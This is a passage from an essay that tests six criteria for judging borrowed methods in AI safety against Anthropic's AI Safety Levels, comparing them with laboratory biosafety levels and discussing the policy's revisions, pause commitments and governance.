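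Most of the seven do well on the first two criteria, which an author can meet by writing carefully. Only Pan and colleagues fully meet the third, which requires data from a real system.

Adding up the answers would be a mistake. The product of failure rates and the factory design each get four yeses, and neither has been tested. The lack of testing is a much bigger problem for the product, because somebody could quote its figure as the risk of an attack. Dai and colleagues only offer the factory design for others to try.

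### A test on AI Safety Levels

The criteria came partly from these seven cases, so their fit with the cases is unsurprising. A fairer test is Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which the company loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of microbiology laboratories.

There are four biosafety levels, and each adds working practices, equipment and building features to the one below. At the highest, researchers who study viruses such as Ebola may wear full-body suits with their own air supply. According to the trade publication Lab Manager, a risk assessment determines the level, which depends on what the researchers are doing and on the volume and concentration of the material. A laboratory that tests one patient's blood for a virus may therefore work at a lower level than one that grows litres of the same virus. Microbes are classified separately into risk groups, which correlate with biosafety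 levels but aren't equivalent to them, according to a University of Illinois safety guide.

The method assumes that researchers can study the microbe, or a close relative, to learn how it spreads, that they can describe an experiment before they begin, and that physical barriers will contain what they work with. Even so, the US manual, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, says that no single document could cover every combination of risks and precautions.

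Anthropic (2023) introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. ASL-1 covered systems that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities, including Anthropic's Claude 2. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act autonomously to a limited degree. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever it couldn't meet the requirements of the next level.

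Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that the highest biosafety levels include pathogens that already exist, whereas the higher ASLs were for systems that nobody had built. It therefore planned to define ASL-4 only when it was about to train its first ASL-3 model. In October 2024 it stopped using "ASL" for models and kept the term only for sets of safeguards, which brought the comparison closer to biosafety.

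Anthropic (2026) reports that the policy led it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons, and that the company activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. But it found the thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low. Passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high, either. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

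The company also doubted that it could meet the highest levels alone. It cited a RAND report that called the strictest security standard for model weights, meant to stop the world's most capable hackers, "currently not possible".

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July and uses ASLs only for the safeguards on existing models. It calls fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and instead describes the argument a developer should make about the risk, which is closer to a safety case. Anthropic now promises to delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over its competitors. It can still pause at other times. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on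 30 November the company's chief executive announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

Thresholds remain hard to judge under the new policy, including the early-warning threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors days later that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. By contrast, a microbiologist choosing a biosafety level normally has a sample to examine.

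In 2023, the third and fifth criteria would have pointed to the two problems that Anthropic later reported. Nobody had yet tested whether evaluators could tell when a model had crossed a threshold, and AI had no equivalent of the institutions behind biosafety levels. The US biosafety manual is advisory, but two government agencies publish it, and more than 200 specialists contributed to the latest edition. By contrast, Anthropic wrote its own levels and judged its own models against them.

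The result on the fourth criterion is mixed. Anthropic erred towards caution by applying the stricter safeguards when a model came close to a threshold. But it found that some of its early evaluations had left out basic prompting techniques, which could make a model look less capable than it was.

The case also exposes a flaw in the sixth criterion. Anthropic clearly passes, because it published an account of what had gone wrong and changed its policy. But a promise to pause is valuable only if the company can't easily withdraw it when keeping it becomes expensive, so the willingness to revise that is good in someone proposing a formula can be a weakness in someone making a commitment. For commitments, the criterion should also cover whether an independent body has to approve the change. Anthropic's board must approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects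 most of the board's members, but the policy doesn't require approval from anyone outside the company's governance.

A laboratory that contains its virus protects the neighbours from that virus whatever other laboratories do. Anthropic, however, argues that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe. An author could easily have missed this difference even when applying the second criterion, which requires a list of conditions but doesn't reveal which ones are missing. The criteria are also much easier to apply now, when the scheme's history is known, than they would have been in 2023.

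### Would strict criteria discourage first attempts?

If Ord had waited until he could answer yes to all six questions, he might never have published his half-life model, and Hamilton would have had nothing to test. New ideas are usually incomplete at first, and criteria that penalized them for it would do more harm than good.

The criteria for judging a borrowed method depend on whether it is used to suggest a question or to support a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes analogies that aid discovery from analogies that justify a belief, though it adds that the two often overlap. In the nineteenth century, some physicists thought that atoms gave off light much as tuning forks give off sound, so they searched the spectrum for the patterns that a vibrating object would produce. Quantum theory later showed that the explanation was wrong, but the analogy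 had given them something definite to look for.

A borrowed method used to suggest a question needs to meet only the first and sixth criteria. Its author should present the idea as a question and say what would answer it. "Do AI agents have a half-life?" easily meets this standard. A borrowed method used to support a conclusion has to meet every criterion relevant to that conclusion, and the standard should be stricter when a mistake could do more harm. A company that used the half-life to decide whether an agent could safely handle refunds would need to test it on refunds first.

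Problems arise when people repeat a question as if it were a conclusion. Ord's paper was careful, but someone could take its formula, calculate a 99 per cent horizon and put the result in a sales brochure. Whoever draws the conclusion has to do the checking, even if somebody else borrowed the method. According to the encyclopedia, a misleading analogy can also become entrenched as researchers begin to produce data that fit it. This is a good reason to set a date for testing a promising idea, even when no decision depends on it yet.

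### Would people just tick the boxes?

A company could answer all six questions and learn nothing. The Nimrod's safety case also went through an official process, and people completing this table for their own product would be tempted to write "yes" wherever they could defend it.

Readers can make it harder to give an unsupported yes by asking for the evidence, such as the test data or the name of the person who can stop a release. It also helps if someone who would prefer a different answer fills in the table. A rival engineer who wants to show that multiplying the safeguards' failure rates gives the wrong result will look harder for shared weaknesses than the team that built the safeguards.

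Honest reviewers may disagree. A stricter reader could give Ord a "no" for testing, since Hamilton did most of it, and a more generous one could give Buhl and colleagues some credit for suggesting how a regulator might use a safety case. To measure this disagreement, two people could apply the criteria separately to the same papers and count how often their answers match. A criterion they often disagreed about would need a clearer definition before anyone used it to approve or reject a safety claim.
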